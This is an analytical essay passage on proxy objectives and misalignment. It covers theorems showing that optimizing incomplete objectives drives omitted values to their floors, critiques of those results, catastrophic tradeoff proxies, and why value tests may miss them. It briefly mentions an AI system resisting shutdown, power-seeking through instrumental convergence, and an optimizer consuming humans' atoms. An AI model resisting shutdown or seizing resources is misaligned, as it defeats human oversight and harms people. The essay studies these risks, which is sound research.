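Another kind of partial optimizer picks at random among plans that are good enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this makes truly extreme options unlikely. In the linear example, a plan drawn uniformly from all feasible plans has 2.5 hours of rest on average. If the plan must score at least 24 out of 30, it can have at most two hours of rest, and the average falls to half an hour. In general, a plan that scores at least s can have at most 10 − s/3 hours of rest, so raising the required score lowers the maximum rest even though the program never searches for the best plan.

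The random draw matters because a threshold alone still allows every extreme plan above it. *Edge instantiation* warns that a program that accepts any good-enough plan may end up with an extreme one if another step in its search maximizes something, such as the disk space saved.

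## When is the loss provably unlimited?

The van crew's loss was limited because rest can't fall below zero hours. Other things can get worse for much longer. A street, for example, can keep getting noisier, and each increase may hurt the residents more than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that every incomplete objective can push true utility below any given level under one main condition, which is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

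### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. True utility, U, turns the list into a single number. A second function, C, measures how far the resources a state requires exceed those available, so there are enough resources for a state when C is zero or less. The feasible set contains the states that meet this condition and have every attribute i at or above its floor, b_i.

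U and C are both continuous, so tiny changes in the state make only tiny changes in them. Both are also strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is always better and always takes more resources. The proofs rely heavily on the fact that giving up a little of any attribute always frees some resources.

Zero has no special meaning on these scales, and attributes can take negative values. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), treats the floors as limits that come from outside the system, such as users changing their behavior or society regulating the product. Such a floor may be far below anything people have experienced so far.

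The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L) and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those J. The machine changes the world gradually, so each attribute has a rate of change at every moment, and the state at time t is the starting state plus all the changes up to then. Every state must be feasible, and the proxy score must eventually approach its feasible maximum.

The model doesn't specify the route the machine takes, so the two main theorems cover any optimizer that eventually succeeds. Their proofs don't require gradual movement, so a machine that jumped straight to the best-scoring state would do the same damage. Gradual movement matters only if people can step in along the way. The model also contains no uncertainty, and only the machine changes the state of the world.

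### Omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 concerns a machine whose actions make the world converge to a final state. In that state, every omitted attribute is at its floor.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the final state leaves an omitted attribute, such as quiet, even slightly above its floor. Lowering quiet by a small amount frees some resources, because C is strictly increasing. Because C is continuous, the machine can then raise a named attribute, such as speed, slightly and still be in a feasible state. The proxy increases with speed and doesn't depend on quiet, so this new state scores higher than the final one. That contradicts the assumption that the final state has the highest feasible score, so quiet must be at its floor.

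This argument holds for any feasible set that fits the model, but with tradeoff proxies the result depends on the set's shape. Cross and colleagues draw a case where the proxy rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet its best feasible point has no satisfaction. With a differently shaped feasible set, the best point could have included some of both.

This proof does not use true utility, so whether the final state is bad depends on how low the floors are and how much people mind being there.

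### An example with a falling floor

In one example, true utility is U = (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y)), where x and y are two attributes with the resource limit x + y ≤ 10. The proxy is x alone. Each attribute adds less than 1 to true utility however high it goes, but a large negative value of either lowers it greatly. The world starts at the best feasible state, x = 5 and y = 5, where U is about 1.99.

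The machine can raise x only by taking from y. Moving the first two units lowers true utility by about 0.04, which people might not notice. Moving the next two reduces it by about 0.32, and the two after that by about 2.35. Each unit taken from y does about 2.7 times as much harm as the one before, while all the gains from raising x above 5 total at most 0.007. The machine still continues until y reaches its floor.

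| Floor of y | Final x | Final y | Final true utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | about 1.0 |
| −2 | 12 | −2 | about −5.4 |
| −5 | 15 | −5 | about −146 |
| −14 | 24 | −14 | about −1.2 million |

With a floor of zero, people lose half of what they had. With a floor of −5, they lose more than they could have gained by improving both attributes forever, since U can never reach 2. The loss in every row is finite, but a low enough floor would take true utility below any given number.

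In Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), Hadfield-Menell summarizes the result similarly. He says that optimizing a fixed proxy eventually drives certain features to a minimum, or the loss is unbounded "if you don't hit any environmental bounds".

### The compactness condition

Theorem 2 identifies the worlds that behave like this example. The compactness condition requires that, for every level of true utility u, the set of feasible states at least that good be closed and bounded. Continuity of U and C already makes the set closed, meaning that it includes its own edges, so the condition only adds the requirement that the set be bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain informally that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

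The example passes this test. For u = 0, if y is below about −0.69, its term in U is less than −1, and the term for x can't make up for that because it is always less than 1. The same holds with x and y swapped. So in every state within the resource limit where U is at least 0, both attributes are above about −0.7, and the limit then keeps both below about 10.7.

The condition ignores the floors, as Neth points out. This is deliberate, because a test that took the floors into account would exclude hardly anything. A world with limited resources and a floor under every attribute is normally bounded already.

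According to Theorem 2, the compactness condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in the following sense. For any level u and any attribute the proxy omits, there is a threshold B such that, if the attribute's floor is below B, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call such optimization "u-costly". True utility stays at or below u from some point on if the proxy score settles near its maximum, and keeps returning to u or below if the score only keeps returning to near its maximum.

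### Why compactness makes every incomplete proxy dangerous

The proof that compactness leads to unlimited loss reuses the swap from Theorem 1. Suppose the proxy omits quiet, and call a state acceptable if it is feasible, its true utility is at least u, and every attribute other than quiet is above its floor. If no state is acceptable, true utility is below u whatever the machine does. Otherwise the acceptable states form a closed and bounded set, and because the proxy is continuous, some acceptable state has the highest proxy score. Quiet also has a lowest value among the acceptable states, which is the threshold B.

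Now suppose that the floor for quiet is below B. Starting from the acceptable state with the highest score, the machine has room to give up a little more quiet and use the freed resources for a little more speed. The resulting state scores higher than any acceptable state. So as the machine approaches the highest feasible score, it must eventually pass the best score an acceptable state can have, and every state that scores higher than that has a true utility below u.

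In the example with u = 0, the best acceptable score is about 10.69. U is negative once x exceeds that score. The machine can raise x above that score if the floor of y is below about −0.69.

The threshold depends on u, so the theorem is about a family of worlds with lower and lower floors, and no single number limits the loss across all of them. In any one world with given floors, the loss is limited, because U is increasing and true utility therefore can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also write that the machine's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is literally true only if some omitted attribute has no floor.

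The paper lists a low floor as a second criterion alongside compactness. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), names only compactness as the key criterion, and so does the discussion in Hadfield-Menell's thesis. A reader of either could easily conclude that compactness alone guarantees unlimited loss.

### What happens when compactness fails

The other half of Theorem 2 is that if the compactness condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy does not cause unlimited loss. Neth gives a simple case. Feasible states satisfy x + y ≤ 5, and true utility is x + 2y. Giving up a unit of x allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so true utility can rise without limit. If the proxy is y and x cannot fall below b, the machine ends at x = b and y = 5 − b, where true utility is 10 − b. Lowering the floor on x from 0 to −100 therefore raises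 true utility from 10 to 110.

If the proxy is x instead, the final true utility is 5 + b, where b is now the floor of y. With a floor of −100, that is −95. A world that fails the compactness condition can still be ruinous for people who choose the wrong proxy. To choose the right one, they would have to know which attribute is worth more per unit of resource, and people who settle for a proxy may not know that.

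Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general claim by constructing a proxy that avoids unlimited loss whenever the condition fails. In that case, there is an infinite sequence of feasible states, all with true utility of at least some fixed u, along which some attribute grows or falls without limit. If it grows, the proxy can be that attribute alone. The machine visits the states in order, and between each state and the next it passes through one where every attribute takes the lower of its two values. This intermediate state is feasible because lowering attributes only frees resources. True utility may dip between visits, but it keeps returning to at least u while the proxy score rises without limit.

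If the attribute falls without limit, the proxy includes every attribute except that one, with scores chosen to rise along the sequence. This part of the proof is looser than the rest. An attribute that falls without limit passes any floor, so the construction applies only if the attribute has no floor. The proof also uses the Tietze extension theorem to extend the proxy from the sequence to all other states. This ensures that the extended proxy is continuous, but not that it has the strict increase that the model requires. A more careful argument may well fix both problems. The warning about incomplete objectives doesn't depend on this half of the theorem.

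### Sensitivity

Checking compactness directly is awkward, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a simpler test based on *sensitivity*. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it in the current state. Formally, it is (∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i), where s_i is the attribute's value. Sensitivity can fall as an attribute grows because people value further units less, or because further units take more resources to produce.

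Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together ensure compactness. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute increases, and must approach zero as the attribute grows without limit. U and C must both be additively separable, meaning each is a sum of terms, one per attribute. And an extra unit of any attribute must always take at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

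To see why, we can measure each attribute by the resources it uses instead of in its own units. Every feasible state then divides the same fixed total of resources among the attributes, and an attribute's sensitivity is the slope of utility. To move endlessly far from its starting state within that total, a machine has to keep taking resources from at least one attribute. Each unit it takes does at least as much harm as the first, because sensitivity doesn't fall as an attribute shrinks. Each unit it adds elsewhere eventually brings a gain of less than half that harm, and from then on true utility falls without limit. The third requirement ensures that moving far in an attribute's own units also means moving far in resources.

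In the exponential example, the sensitivities are e^(−x) and e^(−y), both about 0.0067 at the start. With a floor of −5, the machine stops where the sensitivity of y is about 148 and that of x is about 0.0000003. A very small amount of resources moved back from x to y would then do nearly 500 million times as much good as it does in x.

The three requirements are sufficient but not necessary. Neth has another example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, where U = x + y and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The third requirement fails because a unit of beauty takes hardly any resources when beauty is very low. The compactness condition still holds because neither attribute can exceed about 4.32, so neither can compensate for a large enough fall in the other. If the proxy is happiness and beauty has a floor of 0, the machine reaches a happiness of about 4.25. Lowering the floor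 to −100 raises happiness by only about 0.07, but reduces true utility to about −96.

Hadfield-Menell sums up the conditions as diminishing returns and shared resources, and calls them "fairly general". Diminishing returns are common when things are going well, but Proposition 1 also requires each further loss to hurt at least as much as the last, however bad things already are. This excludes any true utility with a lower limit, which is one of Neth's objections to the compactness condition itself.

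### The recommender example

The paper's example is a content recommender whose objective includes ad revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and well-being. True utility is the sum of all four attributes. To represent users' limited attention and limited page space, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. Utility has no diminishing returns here, but sensitivity still falls as an attribute grows, because each extra unit takes more resources than the one before.

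Suppose the proxy is the sum of the two named attributes and all the floors are zero. The best state has 5 of everything and a true utility of 20. The machine ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a true utility of about 14.1. If the site began with 7.07 each of diversity and well-being and nothing else, true utility could rise from 14.1 to 20 and then fall back to 14.1. A site that started out more balanced would end up worse off. But the loss could never exceed 5.9, the difference between 20 and 14.1.

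The paper plots true utility for every possible pair of named attributes and reports that each pair ends in a net loss. It wrongly explains this by saying that "this example meets the conditions of Theorem 2". The model requires C to increase with every attribute, but the example's C uses squares, which get larger as an attribute falls below zero. Cutting diversity from 0 to −1 would therefore use up resources instead of freeing them. Even with floors at −100, the machine would stop at zero diversity and zero well-being, because going lower would reduce its revenue. So Theorem 1 fails here too. The loss is limited whatever the floors are, because no feasible state has a true utility below −20.

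One can repair the example by changing what happens below zero, but the result depends on the repair. In one version, each unit below zero frees one unit of resources. If diversity and well-being both have a floor of −10, the machine ends with a true utility of about −4.5, and with floors of −100 it ends at about −176. The loss in this version is unlimited in the theorem's sense. In another version, going below zero frees resources equal to the square of the shortfall, so ten units below zero free 100. Floors of −10 then lead to a true utility of about +4.5, and lower floors bring it closer to zero but never below. Both versions satisfy the model's assumptions about U and C, and both agree with the original wherever all attributes are positive. Whether the loss is limited depends on how much the machine gains by making a bad situation worse, and data from a site in normal operation would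 provide little information about that.

### What the reviewers objected to

Four reviewers assessed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. None reported an error in the proofs, though one had only skimmed the long ones and another hadn't checked them in detail. Their complaints were mostly about the assumptions and what the model represents.

The first reviewer thought that the result relied heavily on the requirement that everything strictly increase, and that a casual reader might think the paper proves more than it does. The reviewer restates Theorem 2 as something close to a tautology: going arbitrarily far must cause arbitrarily large loss, unless there is some way to go arbitrarily far that doesn't. This describes the proof fairly, but it leaves out that the theorem covers every incomplete proxy and every route the machine might take,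 which isn't obvious from the compactness condition.

The same reviewer called additive separability "an incredibly strong assumption" and wondered whether the results were only warped versions of a simpler case with linear utility. The reviewer was partly right, because under Proposition 1 the resource limit becomes linear when attributes are measured by the resources they use. But utility stays curved, and the result depends on that curve. If both were linear, the compactness condition would always fail, as it does in Neth's example with x + 2y. To make the paper easier to follow, the reviewer had recommended linear utility with a curved resource limit, and raised the score to 7 when the authors planned to adopt this. The published theorems still allow general functions, but the recommender example uses linear utility and a curved resource limit.

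The second reviewer saw no justification for assuming that utility is strictly increasing, and no connection to established models of human choice or of learning agents. This reviewer also thought it obvious that one could construct examples where a user with an incomplete objective loses a lot. They are easy to construct, but they would show only that some incomplete objectives do great harm in some worlds. The third reviewer welcomed a formal version of Russell's claim and criticized almost only the paper's proposed remedies.

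The fourth reviewer rejected the whole setup, arguing that the model assumes an agent that can do almost anything, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test each objective before relying on it. The first part of this objection is weaker now that general-purpose agents are in wide use, and the model never needed one anyway. It needs only a system that can shift resources away from whatever its objective omits, as a narrow recommender can do with users' attention. The point about testing is stronger, because the theorems assume an objective that nobody revises. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers that maps to a single value can capture human preferences over broad tasks, since people may rank some options only partially or pursue several goals without combining them into one. The theorems can't resolve this doubt, because they all assume such a mapping,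 U.

The meta-review explaining why the conference accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper groups the objections into three concerns: how far the results apply to current systems, how transparent the conditions are, and a more philosophical disagreement. It treats the transparency problem as fixable and concludes that the technical contributions outweigh the other two concerns. It also praises the paper for "formalizing accepted lore", which is probably the right reason to accept it, though a modest one for a theorem about unlimited loss.

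## Does the theorem capture what goes wrong?

People who set an objective usually worry that pursuing it will leave them worse off than before, and seldom that their losses will be unlimited. Neth calls it *proxy failure* when maximizing a proxy eventually lowers true utility, and argues that the compactness condition explains such cases badly. The condition requires the feasible states above any given level of true utility to form a closed and bounded set. Neth considers this too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

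### When a floor prevents the harm

Neth's main example is the world of happiness x and beauty y from the previous section, where true utility is x + y and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. With both floors at zero, the best feasible state has about 3.32 of each attribute, for a true utility of about 6.64. A machine that maximizes happiness alone reduces beauty to zero and reaches a true utility of about 4.25.

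If the world starts with 3 of each attribute, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so using an incomplete objective leaves people slightly better off. The compactness condition holds in both cases, since it doesn't depend on the starting state or the floors. But Neth writes that "the lower bound rescues us", because only the floor stops the machine from trading away more beauty.

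The example avoids a net loss only narrowly. Starting from 2 of each, a floor of about −0.26 for beauty would cancel the gain, and any lower floor would mean a net loss. Starting from 3 of each, any floor below 2 means a net loss. Someone who knows only that the compactness condition holds can't tell whether the floor is above or below these thresholds.

As with the van crew, true utility can also fall on the way to a final state that is better than the starting one. From 2 of each, the machine could first use up the spare resources to raise happiness to 4, which brings true utility to 6. It would then trade away beauty until true utility fell to 4.25. If it moved in a straight line to the same final state, true utility would rise slowly throughout. So whether this case counts as proxy failure depends on the route and on whether we compare the final state with the start or with the peak.

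Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell include a low floor in their theorem. But they say in the introduction, without mentioning floors, that optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy from any initial state eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off. Neth is right to object to that summary, but the objection doesn't refute the theorem.

### A limit to how bad things can get

Neth proves that the compactness condition also excludes every true utility function that has a lower limit. Suppose true utility can never fall below some number m. Then the feasible states with true utility of at least m are all the states within the resource limit. That set is unbounded below, because lowering an attribute only frees resources, so the condition fails.

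A lower limit is plausible. Once a street is so loud that everyone has moved away, further noise may harm nobody. Unbounded utility functions also cause trouble for decisions under uncertainty, because they give some gambles an infinite or undefined expected value.

Neth gives an example with a lower limit by changing true utility from x + y to 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, and the machine behaves exactly as before. Starting from 3 of each attribute, it still leaves people worse off. But the new function fails the compactness condition, which the old one met. The condition is therefore a poor explanation of why things got worse, since whether it holds can change even when the ranking of states doesn't.

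Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could reasonably reply that their theorem is about unlimited loss. A true utility with a lower limit can't fall without limit, so a condition for unlimited loss has to exclude it. The size of the loss also depends on more than the ranking. On the new scale, true utility falls from about 0.998 to 0.986, a drop of roughly 1% of the whole range. If that scale correctly measured how much people care, they would be worse off but might hardly mind.

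### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Theorem 1 implies that a machine that settles on the highest feasible proxy score leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum. Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness to show that this outcome is bad.

*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to a best state. In the happiness example, the only best state has a beauty of 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. It holds even when the world starts with 2 of each, and from there the machine makes people better off. The condition therefore shows only that they could have been even better off.

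*Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the starting state. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and the starting state has higher true utility than every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor. Maximizing the proxy then leaves true utility lower than it was at the start. The best feasible state without beauty has a true utility of about 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if the starting state has 3 of each attribute and fails if it has 2 of each.

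The table applies all three conditions to Neth's examples. In the first four rows, the proxy is happiness. The last row has a different resource limit, 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is y.

| True utility | Start (x, y) | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | True utility, start to end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + y | (3, 3) | Holds | Holds | Holds | 6 to 4.25 |
| x + y | (2, 2) | Holds | Holds | Fails | 4 to 4.25 |
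| 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))) | (3, 3) | Fails | Holds | Holds | 0.998 to 0.986 |
| 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))) | (2, 2) | Fails | Holds | Fails | 0.982 to 0.986 |
| x + 2y | (1, 1) | Holds | Fails | Fails | 3 to 7.17 |

In the last row, the best feasible state has no x at all, so a machine that ignores x reaches it. Compactness and Minimal Balance can therefore each hold without the other. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because a best state is at least as good as the starting state and so can't have the crucial attribute at its floor.

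Actual Balance also depends on where the floors actually are. If beauty couldn't fall below 2, a machine starting from 3 of each would end with 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty. True utility would still be 6, so Actual Balance would fail, as it should.

The new conditions assume less about value. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank. Neth notes that this ranking can be incomplete. This partly answers the conference reviewer who doubted that a single number could capture what people prefer.

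Neth gives a reason to think each condition is likely to hold. For Minimal Balance, Neth imagines the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed budget, and finds it plausible that the best settlement would give something to at least one party the proxy doesn't represent. This is weak support, because the last row of the table describes a best settlement that gives one party nothing. For Actual Balance, Neth appeals to Chesterton's fence, the principle that one shouldn't remove a fence before learning why someone put it up. Neth's thought is that the world is somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. That is plausible for a comfortable town but much less so where the present is terrible, since people in a famine might gladly give up several other things completely to get enough food.

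Actual Balance also comes close to assuming its conclusion. It states that losing all of some omitted attribute would be worse than the present, whatever people gained in return, and Theorem 1 adds that the machine will remove all of it. One reviewer made a similar complaint about Theorem 2. But people can discuss Actual Balance without any topology. For the delivery fleet, they would ask whether any achievable delivery speed would make up for drivers who never rest. They would have to ask again for each new proxy, though, whereas the compactness condition covers every incomplete proxy.

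Neth also extends Theorem 1 to *correlated proxies*, which measure something people don't value in itself but which usually accompanies something they do value. If true utility is x alone and the proxy is y alone, the machine still drives x to its floor, since x and y both use resources. This is one explanation of why correlations break down under optimization. The results apply to uncertain outcomes if each attribute stands for an expected value, but expected values leave out how attributes vary together. For example, people may mind a tired driver far more on an icy road, and average rest and average road conditions don't capture this.

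### Neth's advice

Using a proxy may still be worthwhile if true utility is hard to find out. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility the proxy leads to, and *actual proxy loss* as the starting true utility minus the true utility the proxy leads to. In the happiness example, ideal proxy loss is about 2.40. Actual proxy loss is about 1.75 if people start with 3 of each and about −0.25, a gain, if they start with 2 of each. Finding and maximizing true utility is worthwhile if the effort reduces utility by no more than the ideal proxy loss. But people need to know a lot about true utility to calculate either loss.

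Relying on the axioms of decision theory might avoid proxies altogether, but Neth argues that this gives very little guidance, because the axioms don't restrict what an agent values. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms (for example, it prefers a to c if it prefers a to b and b to c) behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function, even if nobody has written the function down. An AI system could satisfy all the axioms and still have a utility function that leads it to kill everyone.

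Another response is to keep changing the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest. Neth objects that their method for choosing each new proxy requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Using several proxies at once helps somewhat, but all of them can miss the same attribute.

Neth is most sympathetic to what the paper calls "chill optimization", in which people build the best proxy they can, let the optimizer work until things start getting worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Suppose the machine in the happiness example starts from 2 of each and uses the spare resources first. Someone who stopped it as soon as true utility began to fall would keep a true utility of almost 6, instead of ending with 4.25.

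This doesn't guarantee an improvement, since things could get worse from the first step. It's often hard to know which way true utility is moving. The damage may appear only after a delay, or a natural disaster may lower true utility while the optimizer is doing good. Institutions may have legal reasons to keep using a failing measure, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth considers switching systems off a more tractable problem than constructing an optimal proxy for every state.

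### The dilemma for decision theory

Decision theory advises people to maximize a utility function, but they have to choose which one. Neth distinguishes broad utility functions, which depend on many features of the world, from narrow ones, which depend on a few, such as money. A broad function may capture what people value, but they can't write it down. Marklund and colleagues argue that specifying even a merely safe objective would take a prohibitive amount of information. People can write down a narrow function, but maximizing it leads to proxy failure whenever Actual Balance holds.

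Neth compares this to a dispute about induction in the 1940s. Nelson Goodman objected that Rudolf Carnap's formal logic of induction gave sensible results only with the right choice of basic predicates. Carnap agreed that a separate theory would have to supply them. Decision theory similarly needs a separate account of what to maximize.

Neth concludes that consequentialist decision procedures, which choose actions by maximizing some measure of their outcomes, often defeat themselves in the long run. Neth applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. The conclusion probably goes too far for cost-benefit analysis. Theorem 1 covers only processes that move society toward the highest-scoring feasible state, and an agency that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between two bridges isn't doing that. The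 criticism fits better when an institution tries to maximize the same number for years. In Neth's example, a university department that maximizes its publication count at first produces more good research, then floods journals with variations of the same paper.

Neth uses the same reasoning to defend people who are accused of moving the goalposts because they ask for a harder test of intelligence whenever an AI system passes the current one. A test is a proxy for intelligence, and if a system can pass it without general intelligence, people have found a fault in the proxy and have good reason to replace it.

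### Proxies that mention everything

All of this concerns subset proxies. Cross and colleagues study tradeoff proxies, which increase with every attribute but may weight the attributes differently than true utility does.

The paper defines harm relative to a level of true utility, η, that is below the highest possible. A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if expected true utility ends up at or below η as optimizing power grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimizer is used. It is *catastrophic* if η is the lowest possible value. The term "η-catastrophic" can mislead, because η may be only slightly below the best possible value, so such a proxy could be only mildly disappointing. The definition is also strict in one respect. If two states tie for the highest proxy score and only one of them is terrible, some optimizer could settle on the good one, so the proxy doesn't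 count as catastrophic.

Theorem 6.1 concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

One direction of the proof is easy. A tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute, so its highest-scoring state must be on the frontier, and an optimizer can approach that state. If the proxy is η-catastrophic, true utility there is at most η. For the other direction, Cross and colleagues take any frontier state and construct a tradeoff proxy that scores highest there and nowhere else. Apart from the chosen state, all states at least as good in every attribute lie outside the feasible set, so they can fit a curved surface around these states that touches the feasible set only at the chosen one. The proxy gives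 every point on this surface the same score and gives the feasible states beneath it lower scores.

In Neth's happiness example, the frontier is a curve whose ends have a true utility of about 4.25. Some proxy that counts both happiness and beauty is therefore as harmful as one that leaves beauty out. A weighted sum would do this much harm only if its weights were badly wrong. If the proxy weighs happiness twice as heavily as beauty, true utility ends at about 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. If it weighs happiness five times as heavily, true utility ends at about 5.80. Beauty falls to zero only if happiness has at least 19 times the weight.

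Other tradeoff proxies are more dangerous. The proxy x + 2^y/20 rises with both attributes, but each further loss of beauty lowers the score by less than the one before. Maximizing it drives beauty to its floor, however low the floor is. With a floor of −100, true utility ends at about −96, the same as if the proxy had omitted beauty. So including an attribute in the objective may not protect it if the attribute's weight shrinks as the attribute declines.

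Cross and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that runs a restaurant with a budget for ingredients, where the two attributes are meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent has accurate data on both, so measurement errors play no part. Better ingredients mean fewer but more satisfying meals. The state with the most meals and no satisfaction is at one end of the frontier, so by the theorem some tradeoff proxy leads there, and owners who hoped for a compromise could end up with that state instead.

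The size of the error this takes depends on the shape of the frontier. When the frontier is nearly flat, a slight error can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an agent that must pass through an unpleasant state, worth −1, to reach a valuable goal, and then has a long wait before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each round takes 50 steps on average. Repeating the round then earns 1.98 per step. Suppose also that the proxy mistakenly gives the unpleasant state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's. Under the proxy, staying in that state forever scores 5 per step, while repeating the round scores only 2.1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

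A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible set contains a state that is neither above nor below any other, where "above" means at least as high in every attribute and higher in at least one. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus with two such corners. People like one corner best and the other least, and the proxy reverses that ranking. They call feasible sets like this "not terribly natural". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules them out except in the trivial case of a single feasible state, because the state with every attribute at its floor is below all the others. If every attribute can reach its maximum at once, no tradeoff proxy does harm, but Cross and colleagues consider such worlds equally unnatural.

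### Could a test screen out the bad proxies?

Cross and colleagues consider a test that developers might use to check an agent's values before deploying it. The test limits the share of states on which the agent and people disagree, with all values on a scale from 0 to 1. If people rate no state as a perfect 1, the test must allow no disagreement at all to exclude every catastrophic proxy. For example, a railway junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, and an agent that is wrong about one of them could still be catastrophic.

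The requirement is looser if people consider some states perfect. Suppose they rate 100 of the 1,024 settings as perfect and use at least three different ratings. A catastrophic proxy must disagree with them on at least 101 settings, because it has to score all the perfect ones lower than people do and at least one of the worst higher. This tolerance comes partly from the strict definition of a catastrophe. An agent that gives a train crash the same top score as the perfect settings is wrong about only one setting, and it might still choose the crash.

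In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough to exclude every catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues study a version that samples states at random and limits how often the agent's values differ from people's by more than a set tolerance. However small the tolerance and the permitted failure rate, they can construct a catastrophic proxy that passes. It copies people's values almost everywhere but adds a very narrow spike at the worst state, which the random samples will probably miss and a strong enough optimizer will find.

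These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that the proofs don't show that training is likely to produce one. They describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned with people. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the values that training might produce.

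One candidate is a *simplicity prior*, which makes a function more probable if short computer programs can produce it. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up post to the paper, explains that the probability of catastrophe then depends on the programming language, because the language determines how long each program is. One can design a language in which the shortest programs all produce a particular catastrophic proxy, which makes catastrophe almost certain, or one in which they all produce a safe proxy, which makes it almost impossible. A reader of the post also questioned using a simplicity prior at all, since a function learned from massive amounts of data may be about as complex as the data.

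Cross and colleagues recommend designing systems that limit how hard they optimize, instead of relying only on training before deployment. The case for this doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk, though such an estimate would help developers decide how much performance to give up to limit optimization.

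## Does the real world force trade-offs between named and omitted values?

In their proofs about unlimited loss, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that raising any attribute takes resources and lowering it frees some. The assumption allows resources to lie idle, so a crew that wastes four hours a day in queues could deliver more parcels and rest more. But it rules out cases where raising one attribute makes another easier to raise, as when brake maintenance keeps vans on the road. It also leaves out the cost of taking a resource from whoever has it now.

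### Why resources are contested

Time, land, energy, matter, attention and computing power are finite, and nearly all of them have many uses. Goals can therefore conflict even when they are compatible in themselves. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Everything could be red cubes, but if energy is short, each project uses energy the other needs.

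Yudkowsky applied this to people, writing that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else" (a remark repeated in the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?*). In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (Caplan 2016), he argued that a machine that maximizes paperclips gives up some paperclips by leaving you alive.

The forum post adds that living things are a store of energy. It includes an estimate, made from memory, that burning a square meter of the biosphere gives about ten times the energy of collecting sunlight on the same area for a day. If this is right, an optimizer that burned everything would gain only about ten days' worth of sunlight, and could do so only once. The lasting conflict is over the ground, because solar panels take light that plants would have used.

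Resources help with most objectives, so an optimizer with wide reach has some reason to acquire all of them. *Instrumental convergence* is the usual name for this idea. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes it precise for agents that maximize expected utility and whose goals are unknown. If one position offers every option that another does and more, such an agent is at least as likely to choose the first as the second.

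But Tarsney also proves that many positions can't be ranked without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. The first position is better for an agent that likes every outcome but one, and the second is better for an agent that likes only one. Which resources an optimizer will compete for therefore depends partly on its objective.

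### Idle capacity

Suppose the world has a capacity of 10 and starts with 3 units each of x and y. Each unit takes one unit of capacity, so 4 units are idle. True utility is √x + √y, and the proxy is x alone. A program that uses idle capacity first goes through these stages:

| Stage | x | y | Idle capacity | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.46 |
| Idle capacity used up | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.38 |
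| Two units taken from y | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Last unit taken from y | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

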